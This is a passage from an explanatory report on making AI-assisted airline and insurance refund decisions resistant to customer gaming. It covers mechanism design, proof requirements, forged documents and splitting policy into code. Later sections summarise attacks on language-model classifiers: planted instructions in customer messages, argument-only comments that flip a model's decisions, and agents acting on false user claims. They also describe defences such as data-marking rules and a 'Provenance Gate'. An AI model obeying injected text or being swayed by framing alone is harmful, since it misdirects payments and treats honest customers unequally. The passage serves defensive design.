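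When a rule is unclear, a customer's manner may also affect the outcome. In DRIP-R, customers who were more extraverted or more neurotic tended to get outcomes closer to their own goals, while more agreeable customers tended to get outcomes closer to the company's. The correlations were weak, at most about 0.11, and the customers were simulated. But an airline would have trouble defending any such difference between two customers whose cases had the same facts.

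The customer with a panic disorder is a case like this, because the invented airline has never defined "illness". If the airline can't say which category is right, neither answer is an error. The auditor should put such cases in a separate set and list every category the policy can reasonably support. If rewording a case moves it to a category outside the list, that is an error. Moves within the list show that the category depends on wording when it should depend on the policy, and many such moves are a reason to rewrite the policy before changing the model. Borkakoty and colleagues found some support for starting with the policy. When they gave the agents a fixed rule for each unclear passage, scores for following the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale.

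An answer key can also be wrong when the policy is clear, because its author may overlook a permitted outcome. Borkakoty and colleagues cite an example from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which Anthropic published in January 2026. While working on an airline booking task from τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that led to a valid but unintended solution. The same could happen in a refund test if a front end told a passenger to buy a business class upgrade and then cancel. The auditor should read any conversation with an unexpected outcome before scoring it, and count it as gaming only if the back end received a value that the customer's facts did not support.

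## Choosing categories, payments and proof that make gaming unprofitable

A better front end will misread fewer messages, but it can't stop a healthy customer from writing that they have the flu. The airline can make that lie less profitable by changing which facts affect a refund, how much money depends on each, what proof customers have to send and how much of this it makes public. It can settle these rules before it chooses a model. Most of these changes also leave honest customers worse off in some way.

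### Giving less weight to facts people can fake

Suppose an insurer covers food that spoils in a power cut, and two customers have each lost $100 worth. The first reports $100. The second is willing to exaggerate, and does so more when the insurer pays more per reported dollar. If the insurer pays the full amount reported, the second customer claims $200 and gets $100 more than the first. If it instead pays everyone a fixed sum plus 50 cents per reported dollar, the second customer claims only $150 and gets $25 more than the first, so halving the rate cuts the unfair difference to a quarter.

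But this is unfair in a different way, because someone who really lost $200 now gets only $50 more than someone who lost $100.

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik work out the best balance between these two errors. In their model, the designer sees

x = η + mβγ

where η is the true value, β is the weight that the rule gives to x, and m is how easy x is to manipulate. The last term, γ, is the person's gaming ability, which covers both skill and willingness. If everyone had the same γ, the designer could subtract the same amount from every report. The harm comes from differences between people, because the designer can't tell a large loss from a large exaggeration.

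In their numerical example, m is 1, and true values and gaming abilities are unrelated and vary by the same amount. Once the designer has corrected for the average exaggeration, the average squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from paying too little for real differences, and the second is the error from paying for exaggeration. A weight of 1 gives an error of 1, which is no better than ignoring the reports. A designer who kept re-estimating the weight from the latest reports would settle at about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

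At a weight of 0.68, the payments already match the best estimate that the reports allow, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no damage and immediately reduces exaggeration. But the lower weight is hard to keep. At 0.59 people exaggerate less, and their more honest reports would then justify a weight of 0.74. An analyst who noticed this would recommend raising the weight, and the exaggeration would return. An airline manager who cancels audits because nobody is ever caught lying makes the same mistake.

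The advice can also be wrong when "gaming ability" is partly what an institution wants to measure. A college may value the ability to study for a test, for example, and Frankel and Kartik show that a higher weight can then be best. This exception rarely applies in ordinary claims handling. In UT Austin News' *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion Annually*, the economist Michael Geruso similarly recommends that payment formulas give less weight to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate.

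An airline could go further and base refunds only on facts in its own records that nobody can fake, such as how many days before departure the customer cancels. But people who fall ill tend to cancel late, so the airline would refund people who plan ahead and refuse people with flu.

### A field experiment with phones in Kenya

The best practical test of these ideas comes from Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya often decide how much to lend by analysing how applicants use their phones, and borrowers have learned to change their phone use to borrow more. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes an app that imitated such a lender for 1,557 smartphone owners but gave them small payments instead of loans.

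In some weeks the app only recorded normal phone use. In others it paid people to change one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every call they received. This showed how hard each behaviour was to manipulate. The number of texts people sent was 49 times more responsive to payment than the number of people they called during working hours.

In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Björkegren and colleagues randomly assigned each person a standard rule, which was designed as if behaviour would stay the same, or a robust rule, which allowed for the manipulation they had measured. They also varied whether people learned only the goal or saw the whole formula. Those who saw the formula got a calculator with sliders. The researchers rounded the formula to whole shillings because focus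 groups had struggled with decimals.

The standard rule for income added 0.625 cents for each call made and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule reduced the weight on calls slightly, to 0.542 cents, but cut the weight on texts to 0.107 cents because texting is easy to change. The table shows how far payments typically were from the right amount, across all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

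| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error if nobody games | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Actual error, people told only the goal | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual error, people shown the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The first row shows that if nobody had gamed the rules, the robust rule would have been less accurate than the standard rule by 8 cents, or about 2%. For the income rule alone, the difference was 1 cent. When people saw the formula, the robust rule's error was 11% smaller than the standard rule's. Publishing the standard rule increased its error by 23%, but publishing the robust rule in its place limited the increase to 9.3%.

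This is good evidence that accounting for manipulation helps, though the size of the benefit may differ for other services. The improvement for income alone was small enough that it could be due to chance. Phone use also predicted people's characteristics poorly, so both rules were typically wrong by about as much as the average payment.

The experiment also provides evidence on two simpler remedies. Dropping every fact that is easy to fake sometimes threw away useful information in simulations, and the robust rule did better. Retraining the rule whenever behaviour changes came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

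Few companies could run a similar experiment, but a designer can ask people which facts are easiest to fake. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and local staff, to predict how phone users would respond to payments. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). Even so, in simulations, a rule based on the guesses did much better than the standard rule for one characteristic and only slightly worse for another.

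Participants in Nairobi had to make real calls and send real texts, whereas an airline customer only has to type. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the best weight to put on a signal approaches zero as the signal becomes easier to manipulate. By that logic, a customer's claim to have the flu, without proof, should have very little effect on how much the airline pays.

### Narrowing the notch

For an airline with two categories, moving less money means reducing the $400 gap between them, as the $150 cancellation fee considered earlier would do. Suppose it instead gives customers whose plans have changed a $200 credit, and withholds the credit from anyone it catches lying. If h is what an honest customer gets, and G is still the full refund, the break-even audit rate becomes

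p* = (G − h − c) / (G + F)

With a $400 penalty, the rate falls from 47.5% to 22.5%. With no penalty, it falls from 95% to 45%. The second reduction may be more useful, because the credit still gives customers something to lose where the law doesn't allow fines.

These figures assume that customers value the credit at its full $200. Someone who rarely flies might value it at $100, and the rate with a $400 penalty would then be 35%.

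The credit would also cost more than the misreports it is meant to prevent. At face value, giving $200 to each of the 9,000 healthy customers costs $1.8 million a month, while misreports cost the airline $360,000. Even if the credit stopped every misreport, the airline would be $1.44 million worse off. The credit would probably also attract people who now take a flight they would rather miss, so more than 9,000 healthy customers would receive it.

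The airline can work out when narrowing saves money by averaging its losses over all its healthy customers. If a share s of them lie, the average loss is $400 × s per healthy customer. When one in ten lies, that is $40, so a credit that stopped every lie would lose money if it cost the airline more than $40 per healthy customer. A $200 credit might cost $40 or less if most credits expired unused, or if customers spent them on seats that would otherwise have been empty. If each credit cost the full $200, the airline would lose money unless at least half of its healthy customers would otherwise have lied.

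A credit alone also won't stop every lie, because without audits a customer with no scruples still gains $180 by claiming to be ill. The airline would still need audits, which are already cheap in this example. To deter everyone, it needs 475 audits a month without the credit and 225 with it. At $30 per audit, the credit saves $7,500 a month, which doesn't justify spending $1.8 million on it.

Narrowing the payment gap makes more sense when audits can't determine whether a claim is true. Many people with flu never see a doctor, for example, so an auditor may have nothing to check. It also makes more sense when few customers are in the lower-paid category, because each of them receives the extra money whether or not they would have lied. If only 300 customers a month changed their plans and half of them would otherwise falsely claim to be ill, a $200 credit that stopped them would pay for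 itself at face value.

A narrower notch also reduces the damage from errors that involve no lying. In the earlier test, persuasive wording would have earned refunds for about 240 of every 1,000 honest healthy customers, at a cost of $96,000. If those customers would otherwise each have received a $200 credit, the same errors would cost $48,000. An ill customer would lose $200 instead of $400 if the front end misclassified the claim as "change of plans". The customer with a panic disorder would also have less at stake in the dispute over what "illness" means.

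The airline could also remove the notch completely without spending more, by dividing its current $760,000 equally among the 10,000 customers who cancel. Each would get $76, so nobody would gain by lying. But someone with pneumonia would get $76 instead of $400, which defeats the purpose of an illness refund.

Adding intermediate categories discourages lying only if each higher-paying category is harder to fake than the one below it. If "minor illness" paid $200 and "serious illness" paid $400, a liar would claim a serious illness, since typing that takes no more effort.

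### Asking for proof that costs a liar more

Requiring proof can make the higher-paying category harder to fake. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986), the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont describe people by the claims they can make. A healthy passenger can pass as ill, but not as someone whose flight the airline cancelled. A designer should therefore tie payments to claims that ineligible people can't make.

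Sometimes a company can pay the right customers only if some of them exaggerate. Suppose the airline wants to refund both mildly and seriously ill customers, but asks for proof of a doctor's appointment only from those who claim a serious illness. If it pays for "mild illness", healthy customers will claim it, because they need no proof. If it pays only for "serious illness", healthy customers can't provide the proof, so the right people get refunds, but mildly ill customers who saw a doctor have to exaggerate to get theirs.

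Green and Laffont show that such cases arise when one person can pass as a second, and the second as a third, but the first can't pass as the third. When no claims follow this pattern, the designer can get the same outcomes from a rule that lets everyone tell the truth. The airline can fix the problem by renaming its category to "illness with a doctor's appointment", which both ill customers can honestly choose. A category that forces deserving people to exaggerate is badly designed even if it pays the right people, because they learn that telling the truth doesn't work.

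In other theories, the payer can spend money to find out the truth. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), Robert Townsend considers a lender who can't see how well a borrower's business has done without paying for an inspection. If the lender has to decide in advance which reports lead to an inspection, the best contract sets a fixed repayment, and the lender inspects only when the borrower reports being unable to pay it. The lender doesn't need to inspect a borrower who pays in full, because borrowers gain nothing by falsely claiming to have done well.

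*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2014), by Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman, applies similar reasoning to a single prize that several people want, such as one free seat on an airline's next flight. One person gets the prize by default, without a check, unless someone else reports a value that is high enough even after subtracting the cost of checking it. In that case, the strongest such claimant is checked and wins if the report is true. Airline refunds differ because one customer's refund doesn't use up another's. Still, both theories support leaving the ordinary outcome unchecked and asking for proof only from people who want more.

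Proof works best when it costs honest people little and liars a lot. Suppose a doctor's note costs an ill customer $10. A healthy customer has to deceive a doctor or forge the note, which raises the total cost of lying from $20 to $120. With a $400 penalty, the break-even audit rate falls from 47.5% to 35%. If faking the note raised the total cost of lying to $400, the airline wouldn't need audits.

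Requiring a note reduces the number of audits from 475 to 350 a month, which saves the airline $3,750, but the 1,000 ill customers spend $10,000 on notes. Counting everyone's money, the note is worth requiring only if an audit costs more than $80, or if the airline can't run audits.

Some ill customers won't be able to get a note. If there are 50 of them, they lose $20,000 a month. The airline could reduce this loss by paying $150 without a note and the full $400 with one. A healthy customer who claims to be ill without a note then gains $130 instead of $380.

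In economics, an ordeal is a burden that people must accept to get a benefit. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan paper, describes how programmes can use ordeals to identify the people who most want help. A long wait on the phone would be a bad ordeal for an illness refund, because waiting is harder for someone with a fever than for someone planning a wedding trip. The designer should first consider which customers would find the proof hard to provide, and then how hard it is.

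### When software can forge the proof

The $120 figure depends on forgery being difficult, and image generators have made it much easier. Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (October 2026) reports that doctored photos and invented paperwork are "now a few taps away", and that insurers say their defences haven't kept pace. Executives at ITC Vegas, an insurance technology conference, gave a similar warning in Insurance Business' *AI-assisted fraud is surging, and insurers are scrambling to keep up* (2026). Retailers face the same problem when customers send photos of damaged goods. TechRadar's opinion piece *AI image tools* (August 2026) links these tools to a form of retail abuse that it puts at billions of dollars.

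These reports show that insurers and retailers are worried, but they are weaker evidence of how often forged proof succeeds. Executives' warnings don't count forged claims, and companies that fight fraud benefit when others take it seriously. A designer can still see how cheaper forgery changes the airline's calculation without a precise count.

Suppose software lets a customer produce a convincing note for $5. The total cost of lying falls from $120 to $25, and the break-even rate with a $400 penalty rises from 35% to 46.9%, almost as high as when no note is required. An ill customer still pays $10 for a real note, twice what the requirement now adds to the cost of lying, so the requirement does more harm than good.

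| Rule | Audit rate with no penalty | Audit rate with a $400 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No note, no credit | 95% | 47.5% |
| $200 credit for changed plans | 45% | 22.5% |
| Note that is hard to forge | 70% | 35% |
| Note that costs $5 to forge | 93.8% | 46.9% |
| Hard-to-forge note and $200 credit | 20% | 10% |

If staff look only at the uploaded note and miss half of the forgeries, these rates double. With a $5 forgery and a $400 penalty, the airline would have to examine about 94% of claims.

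Checking a document against other data, as Allianz's software does with pet insurance invoices, offers limited protection because a forger can copy the date and policy number correctly. A photo or note the customer uploads is still the customer's own evidence, even though it looks more official than a sentence in a chat.

The more reliable remedy is to get the proof directly from the doctor or vet instead of the customer. The airline could give the customer a reference number and ask the doctor's office to confirm the appointment. An insurer could get an invoice from the vet's billing system. A forged document would then be useless unless the customer could also get into the other organisation's records or persuade its staff to lie. That wouldn't stop a dishonest vet, and some ill customers won't want an airline to contact their doctor. The airline should ask the doctor only to confirm that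 an appointment took place, since the diagnosis is private and the refund rarely depends on it.

It also makes sense to save such checks for larger claims. Davison (2026), in *A new fraud threat for insurers*, notes that insurers already include the cost of some fraud in their prices and aim to focus prevention on the biggest cases without alienating trusted customers. For a $15 meal voucher, accepting the occasional lie costs less than contacting anyone. But the limit for skipping checks has to apply to a customer's total claims, or a dishonest customer will split one large claim into several small ones.

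### Publishing the rule or hiding it

Companies often keep their rules secret to make gaming harder, and the Kenyan experiment gives some support for doing so. When participants knew only what the app was meant to guess, 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they saw the formula. Even the robust rule's error was 11% larger when people could see the rule.

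Keeping the rule secret can also cause errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. If this difference is positive, the company would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

They tested this with 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. To withstand gaming, the simulated lender set a higher bar than it needed, expecting good applicants to improve their applications enough to clear it. This worked when applicants knew the lender's rule. When they had to infer it from a small number of other people's results, the lender's error rate was about 9 percentage points higher. Even when they had 4,096 examples, it was still about 4 points higher.

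Qualified applicants suffered most. When applicants had few examples to learn from, the lender refused roughly half of those it would have approved under a published rule. One simulated applicant would have got a loan without changing her application. But most of the people she could learn from had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and was refused too. Applicants with few connections were particularly disadvantaged. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related research in which people learn about a hidden rule mainly from others like themselves, and unequal access to examples leads to unfair outcomes between groups.

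The applicants' responses were simulated. Ghalme and colleagues also show that the price of opacity can be negative, meaning that secrecy sometimes improves decisions. Their Prosper result is consistent with the one from Kenya, where publishing did the most damage to a rule designed as if nobody would game it. The rule that secrecy damaged at Prosper was designed as if everybody knew how to respond. A company should therefore make its rule robust before publishing it, and be wary of hiding a rule that depends on honest people doing something.

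A proof requirement is that kind of rule. If the airline keeps secret that illness claims need a doctor's note, a passenger who spends three days in bed with flu won't know to get one until the claim is refused, by which time they have recovered and it is too late. A habitual liar, or a firm that files claims for a fee, will have learned about the note from an earlier refusal, so the airline ends up accepting their claims and refusing the honest passenger's.

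The law may prevent the company from keeping its rule secret. Björkegren and colleagues note that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. This duty is clearest for fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it applies more clearly to a disability benefit than to a small refund. But a customer who has lost $400 will want a reason whether or not the law requires one, and a company that truthfully explains each refusal will gradually reveal its rule.

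The airline would gain little from secrecy anyway, because its rules are much easier to guess than Colombia's poverty formula. Publishing its definition of illness would mainly help honest customers, who would learn that it matters whether they recover before the flight. It would also prevent some arguments about wording.

The airline should publish its categories, what each one pays, what proof it needs and what happens to people who lie. It should announce roughly how many claims it audits. It can reasonably keep to itself how it picks particular claims for extra checks, because honest customers don't need to prepare for those.

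## Limiting what the model may take from the customer's words

A published definition of illness helps only if the front end applies it to what happened, regardless of how well the customer tells the story. In the paired test, healthy customers who told no lies got refunds because their wording was persuasive. The airline can make this rarer by leaving the model less to decide at several points between the customer's message and the payment.

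### Asking what happened

The front end currently reads a message and picks a category, so the customer has a reason to argue for one. It could instead ask for facts and let code determine the category from them.

Suppose the airline publishes a rule that a passenger who falls ill after booking gets a refund unless they have recovered by the time they cancel. Under the same rule, a recovered passenger still gets a refund if a doctor has advised them not to fly. The front end then has to find out what the illness is, when it began, whether it is over and what a doctor said, instead of choosing between "illness" and "change of plans".

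This deals with some of the earlier customers. The one who had a fever on Monday and recovered by Wednesday now gets a question about recovery. They will answer it if they left the recovery out innocently, but will have to lie to get the money if they left it out on purpose. The tired customer who wrote "acute fatigue" has to name symptoms and a date. Someone willing to exaggerate a symptom may not be willing to invent a date, which would fit the experiments on honesty, though those didn't involve refund claims.

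Some evidence from medicine suggests that this division also improves accuracy. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract facts from patients' records, then used code to apply the treatment guideline. On one set of clinical decisions, accuracy with the small model Qwen3-8B was 83.2% when the model did both steps and 96.3% when code applied the guideline. On another set, the gain was only about one percentage point.

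Their lung cancer test is closer to the airline's problem. Doctors work out a cancer's stage from facts such as the size of the tumour and how far it has spread. An older system had the model name the stage and then applied rules to it. Lu and colleagues had the model report only the facts and computed the stage in code. With Qwen3-8B on English records, the share of exactly correct stages rose from 18.3% to 31.9%. A front end that sends the back end "illness" resembles the older system, because the model has already chosen the category. But 31.9% is poor, and code can't correct facts that the model misread. Larger models would probably misread fewer of them.

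### Turning the message into values

A model still has to read the customer's message, which may contain instructions as well as facts. The airline's instructions belong in the system message, a separate part of the request that the customer can't write in. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that alarms based on a model's confidence missed many of the classifications an attacker had changed. On the models they tested, rules in the system message that marked the incoming text as data stopped most of these changes.

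The model should return each fact in a narrow form, such as a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a short list. It should also quote the customer's exact words for each fact. Code can then check that the quoted words appear in the message, which catches values the model made up. The code doesn't prove that the words support the value, but an auditor can use the quote to check that in seconds.

The model should leave a field empty if the customer hasn't supplied the information. If the customer hasn't mentioned recovery, for example, the front end has to prompt for it, because a model that fills the gap with the most likely answer will usually write "still ill" for anyone who sounds unwell.

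### Checking and confirming each value

The airline should store where each value came from alongside the value. For the customer who has been in bed with flu since Tuesday, the record might look like this:

| Value | Source | What code can check |
|---|---|---|
| $400 fare, leaving Friday | Airline's database | Nothing further needed |
| The passenger is the person who is ill | Customer | The name is on the booking |
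| Flu, began Tuesday | Customer | The booking is older than that, and the passenger hasn't flown with the airline since |
| Still ill | Customer | Nothing |
| No doctor's advice | Customer | Nothing, and the refund doesn't depend on it |

Recording the source of each field's value protects the payment only if the back end checks that source. Each field needs a list of acceptable sources. For example, the value for "The airline cancelled the flight" should come only from the airline's database.

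Code should make these comparisons, because models don't reliably act on a contradiction even when they can see it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested AI agents whose user wrongly described a record as empty, although a search result showed that another item still depended on it. The 27 agents that acted reliably when the claim was true still took the requested action in just under a third of runs when it was false. Surprisingly, they went ahead more often, in about two thirds of runs, when the user said nothing about the record, so the claim seems to have prompted them to check. A fixed comparison in code would have blocked the action every time.

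The customer should then confirm the facts, as users of the Danish prototype do. The front end might display: "You fell ill on Tuesday, you are still ill, and no doctor has advised you about flying. Is that right?" An honest customer can correct a wrong date, which they couldn't do if the screen showed only "Reason: illness".

Confirmation also makes a penalty easier to defend, because a customer caught in an audit can't easily blame the chatbot for a sentence they approved. But an edit button lets people try different answers until one gets the result they want. The airline should collect the confirmation before it shows the result, and keep a record of the old value whenever a customer changes one. The front end should still accept changes, because some will be honest corrections.

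### Splitting the rest of the policy into small questions

Even with dates and yes-or-no answers, someone still has to judge whether a migraine, a hangover or a panic disorder counts as an illness. If a model makes that judgement, it should answer one narrow question at a time, and code should combine the answers.

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes a method that turns a written policy into such a program. The program consists of small questions with fixed answers for a cheap language model, functions that find or count things in the text, and ordinary code that combines the results. One of the paper's tasks is to judge whether a support agent escalated a case exactly when it should have. Under the policy, a case needs escalating once the customer has raised the same unresolved request three times, and messages that add something new don't count. A model given the whole policy has to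 recognise the repeats, leave out the exceptions and keep count. In a SCOPE program, the model can judge the messages separately while code does the counting.

SCOPE raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, from 56% to 82% on this task. A rival method that builds chains of model calls reached 86%. Across all four tasks, SCOPE raised the same model's accuracy from 38–60% to 78–87%.

Larger models depend less on splitting the policy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the whole policy and using extended reasoning, scored between 78% and 96%. The best cheap model running the SCOPE programs scored between 78% and 91%. Newer models are already available, so an airline that can afford one may gain little accuracy from splitting the policy.

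Limiting what the model may take from the customer's words would probably still make its answers more consistent. Mazza and Levi ran each system five times on the task they considered hardest to answer consistently. GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once on 37% of cases and Gemini on 26%, compared with 5–7% for two cheaper models running the SCOPE program. Inconsistency helps a customer who can resend the same request, because they need only one favourable answer.

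SCOPE's method of finding mistakes in its own programs would also suit an airline. A strong model compares the program with the policy and writes new cases on which the two should disagree. Another model then labels each case from the policy alone, and the case counts only if the labels match. Without this step, accuracy fell by about 4 to 6 percentage points on three tasks and didn't change on the fourth. Mazza and Levi, who work for the company Plurai, didn't test whether persuasive text could change the answers.

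In Rulemapping, a lawyer splits the policy into a tree of conditions joined by "and" or "or", and a model answers yes or no at the end of each branch. Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, tested this on the German law against incitement to hatred. In simplified form, a post breaks that law if it attacks people in a certain way, targets a protected group, and could disturb the public peace. The tree took about a working day to build and refine.

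With the tree, the three best models had a precision of 80–86% on 868 social media posts, meaning at least four in five posts they classed as unlawful were unlawful. Their recall, the share of unlawful posts they found, was 82–89%. With ordinary prompts, the same models had a precision of only 34–49%. One of those prompts contained the legal definitions and explained how they fit together, so the improvement doesn't come simply from telling the model more about the law.

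The tree didn't help every model. GPT-5 mini found only 14% of the unlawful posts with it, because it almost never answered yes to every required condition. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Von Cossel, who is affiliated with the company behind the method, points out that one wrong "no" on a required condition is enough to make the final result a "no". Suppose an ill customer meets five conditions and the model judges each one correctly 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the customer gets the right result only 0.97⁵, or 86%, of the time. The airline should therefore ask the model as few questions as it can.

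How the conditions are joined also affects how easily customers can game the category. A healthy customer needs a false "yes" on every condition they fail if the conditions are joined by "and". When they are joined by "or", one false "yes" is enough, so those questions need the most rigorous testing.

### Arguments that add no fact

Argument can still change a model's answers to small questions. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) measured how often argument alone can produce a wrong answer. Their main target was Jev, the decision model in the earlier wording tests. They used 300 questions from three public benchmarks: yes-or-no questions about a passage, multiple-choice questions about long stories, and ratings of reviews. Jev answered 216 correctly before the attack.

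A language model then wrote comments in favour of a wrong answer. The software attached them to the text with a label showing that they came from outside. The comments could interpret the text, but they couldn't add facts, contradict it, give orders or claim authority. A second model, which wasn't given the right answer, threw out any comment that broke these rules. Since the facts stayed the same, the right answer did too, so every change of answer was a mistake caused by framing alone.

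The comments changed 75 of Jev's 216 correct decisions, or 34.7%. For five other decision models, they changed between 47% and 67%. They changed Jev's decisions on 66% of the questions about long stories, but on only 22% of the yes-or-no questions and 19% of the ratings. This pattern fits the advice to ask narrow questions, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

The result holds up well. Another model rechecked the 75 successes and accepted 65 of them, which would lower the rate to 30.1%. Two people read 30 of the successes, and they never both found a new fact in the same one. When Wang and colleagues repeated the 75 questions five times with the comments in place, 72 got the wrong answer every time. The most debatable comments argued for a different reading of the question, which some people would call fair argument. The attack succeeded on 20 of 58 questions when that approach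 was allowed and on 15 when it was not.

Like the earlier attacks on Jev, this one relied on repeated attempts, averaging 14 queries per success, so a customer with one refund to claim would succeed less often. But the model that wrote the comments was fairly small, and customers can use stronger ones. With a stronger model, the confirmed success rate on a sample of questions rose from 34% to 58%.

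### The Provenance Gate

Wang and colleagues also propose a defence, which they call the Provenance Gate. It sorts text by who wrote it. Let r be the original record of a case, a the later entries from people authorised to change its facts, and u everything that anyone else has added. An ordinary system returns

decision(r, a, u)

The gate runs the model again without u and returns

decision(r, a)

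If the two answers differ, the outside comments caused the change, so the gate holds it back and reports it. The comparison takes at most one extra call to the model. The gate makes it even when the answer seems unchanged, because an outsider's comment could cancel out a genuine correction that arrived at the same time.

The returned decision doesn't depend on u, so no wording of u can affect it, even if the writer knows exactly how the gate works. This guarantee assumes that the model gives the same answer to the same input and that the software labels the source of each text correctly.

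Authorised people may change the facts of a case but not the rule. The gate therefore also has the model check whether any authorised entry reinterprets the rule, and sends any case where one does to a person. In a small test, this check let through every genuine change of fact on Jev but wrongly stopped 45.5% of them on the weakest model.

The gate necessarily stopped all 75 successful attacks on Jev. Four defences that only instruct the model or mark off the comments each stopped 41–57% of them. When Wang and colleagues reran the attack with those four defences in place, the defences cut its successes by only 24–38%. Marking text as data therefore helps against planted commands, but it does much less against an argument, which contains no command for the model to ignore.

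The decision can still be wrong despite the guarantee. If the model misjudges the trusted text, the gate returns the mistake. The gate can't detect a dishonest authorised source, or text that someone has slipped into the original record. It also holds back an outsider's comment that points out a real error until an authorised person takes it up.

### Separating the customer's facts from the argument

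An airline can't apply the gate unchanged to a refund request, because the customer's message contains both the facts and the argument. If the airline treats the message as unauthorised, the gate removes it, leaving only a booking with no reason for cancelling, and every ill customer would lose the refund. If the airline treats the message as authorised, the gate lets all of it through, including the argument.

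A workable version accepts the customer's word only for particular fields. The customer may say what the symptoms are, when they began and whether they have stopped, but may not supply the category, the meaning of the rule or anything in the airline's own records. The front end copies the permitted facts onto a fact sheet. If a model then has to judge whether the condition counts as an illness, it receives the fact sheet and the published definition, but not the customer's message.

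For example, a customer writes, "I'm suffering from acute fatigue after a punishing week and I'm in no state to travel." The fact sheet reads "tired, since Thursday, no other symptoms, no doctor's advice". The model that makes the judgement does not receive the words "punishing" or "in no state to travel". If the published definition excludes ordinary tiredness, the answer should be no.

If the judging model is consistent, two customers with the same fact sheet still get the same outcome, however differently they wrote. But the model that fills in the fact sheet has read the whole message, so the customer's wording can still affect what it records. For instance, it might record "acute fatigue" as a diagnosis. The risk is smallest for dates and greatest for fields that need interpretation, such as symptoms. An auditor can measure the risk by repeating the paired test and comparing fact sheets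 instead of categories. This also shows which field to fix. Wang and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, because in their experiments the facts were complete before any comment arrived.

Removing customers' arguments also removes some that are right. The customer with a panic disorder should be able to make their case to a staff member who has the authority to interpret the definition and can write the answer into the rule for everyone. A fact sheet can also lack a place for something that matters, such as a passenger's sick child, so the form needs a field for other circumstances, and a person should read what customers write there.

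### Keeping the exceptions in code

Once every condition has a value, only logic remains. The airline's rule is a short exception chain, in which one "unless" limits another. Simpson and colleagues tested how well language models handle longer ones, using a made-up law on spacecraft crews. Crew members need 500 flight hours and a licence, unless they are 60 or older. That exemption doesn't apply to orbital missions. Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless. In code, the exemption takes one line:

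exempt = (age ≥ 60 and not orbital) or hours ≥ 1,000

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 cases wrong, and it failed all ten attempts at each of the seven. For example, it rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours, apparently because it treated the second exemption as if it depended on age. Simpson and colleagues then told the model to consider each exemption separately. It wrongly rejected four people instead of seven, but it wrongly accepted 20 others, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%.

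By April the same model, with the original prompt, got 67 of the 68 cases right. On 20 especially hard cases about construction insurance, three of four model configurations wrongly approved the same claim, and the fourth made no mistakes.

Leading models now make few such mistakes, so the failed prompt is a better reason to use code. A sentence that made the model give exemptions more weight also made it grant them to people who didn't qualify. A persuasive customer would want the same result, but persuasion doesn't work on code.

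Code also leaves a fuller record. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked the reasoning that six models gave for decisions under written rules. Depending on the model, 24.8% to 76.7% of the correct decisions came with incomplete grounds. The standard is strict, since a valid argument counts as incomplete if it skips a required condition, but an auditor who wants to know how a refund passed each condition needs a record that covers them all.

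As Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, a rule engine guarantees only that it applies its rules as written. If a programmer writes "or" where the policy needs "and", the engine applies the wrong rule to every customer. The airline should keep a set of cases with known outcomes and test the engine on them after every change to the rules.

### The airline request from start to finish

The customer with flu can now go through the whole chain. The front end takes the booking number, the illness and the Tuesday start from the message, asks whether the customer is still ill, and asks about a doctor. Code finds the booking, sees that it is older than the illness and finds no flight since Tuesday. The customer confirms the facts. A model that sees only the fact sheet agrees that flu is an illness. The back end then applies

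refund = fell ill after booking and (still ill or advised not to fly)

and pays $400. The customer has answered two questions and confirmed one summary, which is about as much as the airline should ask of someone with a fever.

Other customers meet the same steps with different results.

| Customer | What happens |
|---|---|
| Recovered on Wednesday, has a meeting on Friday | Has to answer the question about recovery; the true answer gives no refund |
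| Writes "acute fatigue" after a long week | The fact sheet should say "tired", which gives no refund |
| Says the airline cancelled the flight | The back end uses the airline's own record |
| Adds instructions to the model | The data-marking rules stop most of these; one that works can still set "still ill" to yes |
| Is healthy and writes "flu since Tuesday" | Gets $400 |

In the paired test, persuasive wording moved 24% of honest healthy customers into "illness". If these measures cut that share to 4%, the cost of wrong refunds would fall from $96,000 to $16,000 for every 1,000 customers who write that way. The 4% is a guess, and the airline would have to measure the actual share.

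The 900 healthy customers who say they are ill would still cost up to $360,000 a month. The extra questions might deter a few of them, and some might pick a date that the airline's records contradict. The rest could invent a start date so easily that the airline would need almost as many audits to deter them as it would without the questions. "I've had the flu since Tuesday and I'm still in bed" is a statement of fact in the right form that the airline's records don't contradict, and the customer will confirm it.

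## Detecting manipulation in live decisions

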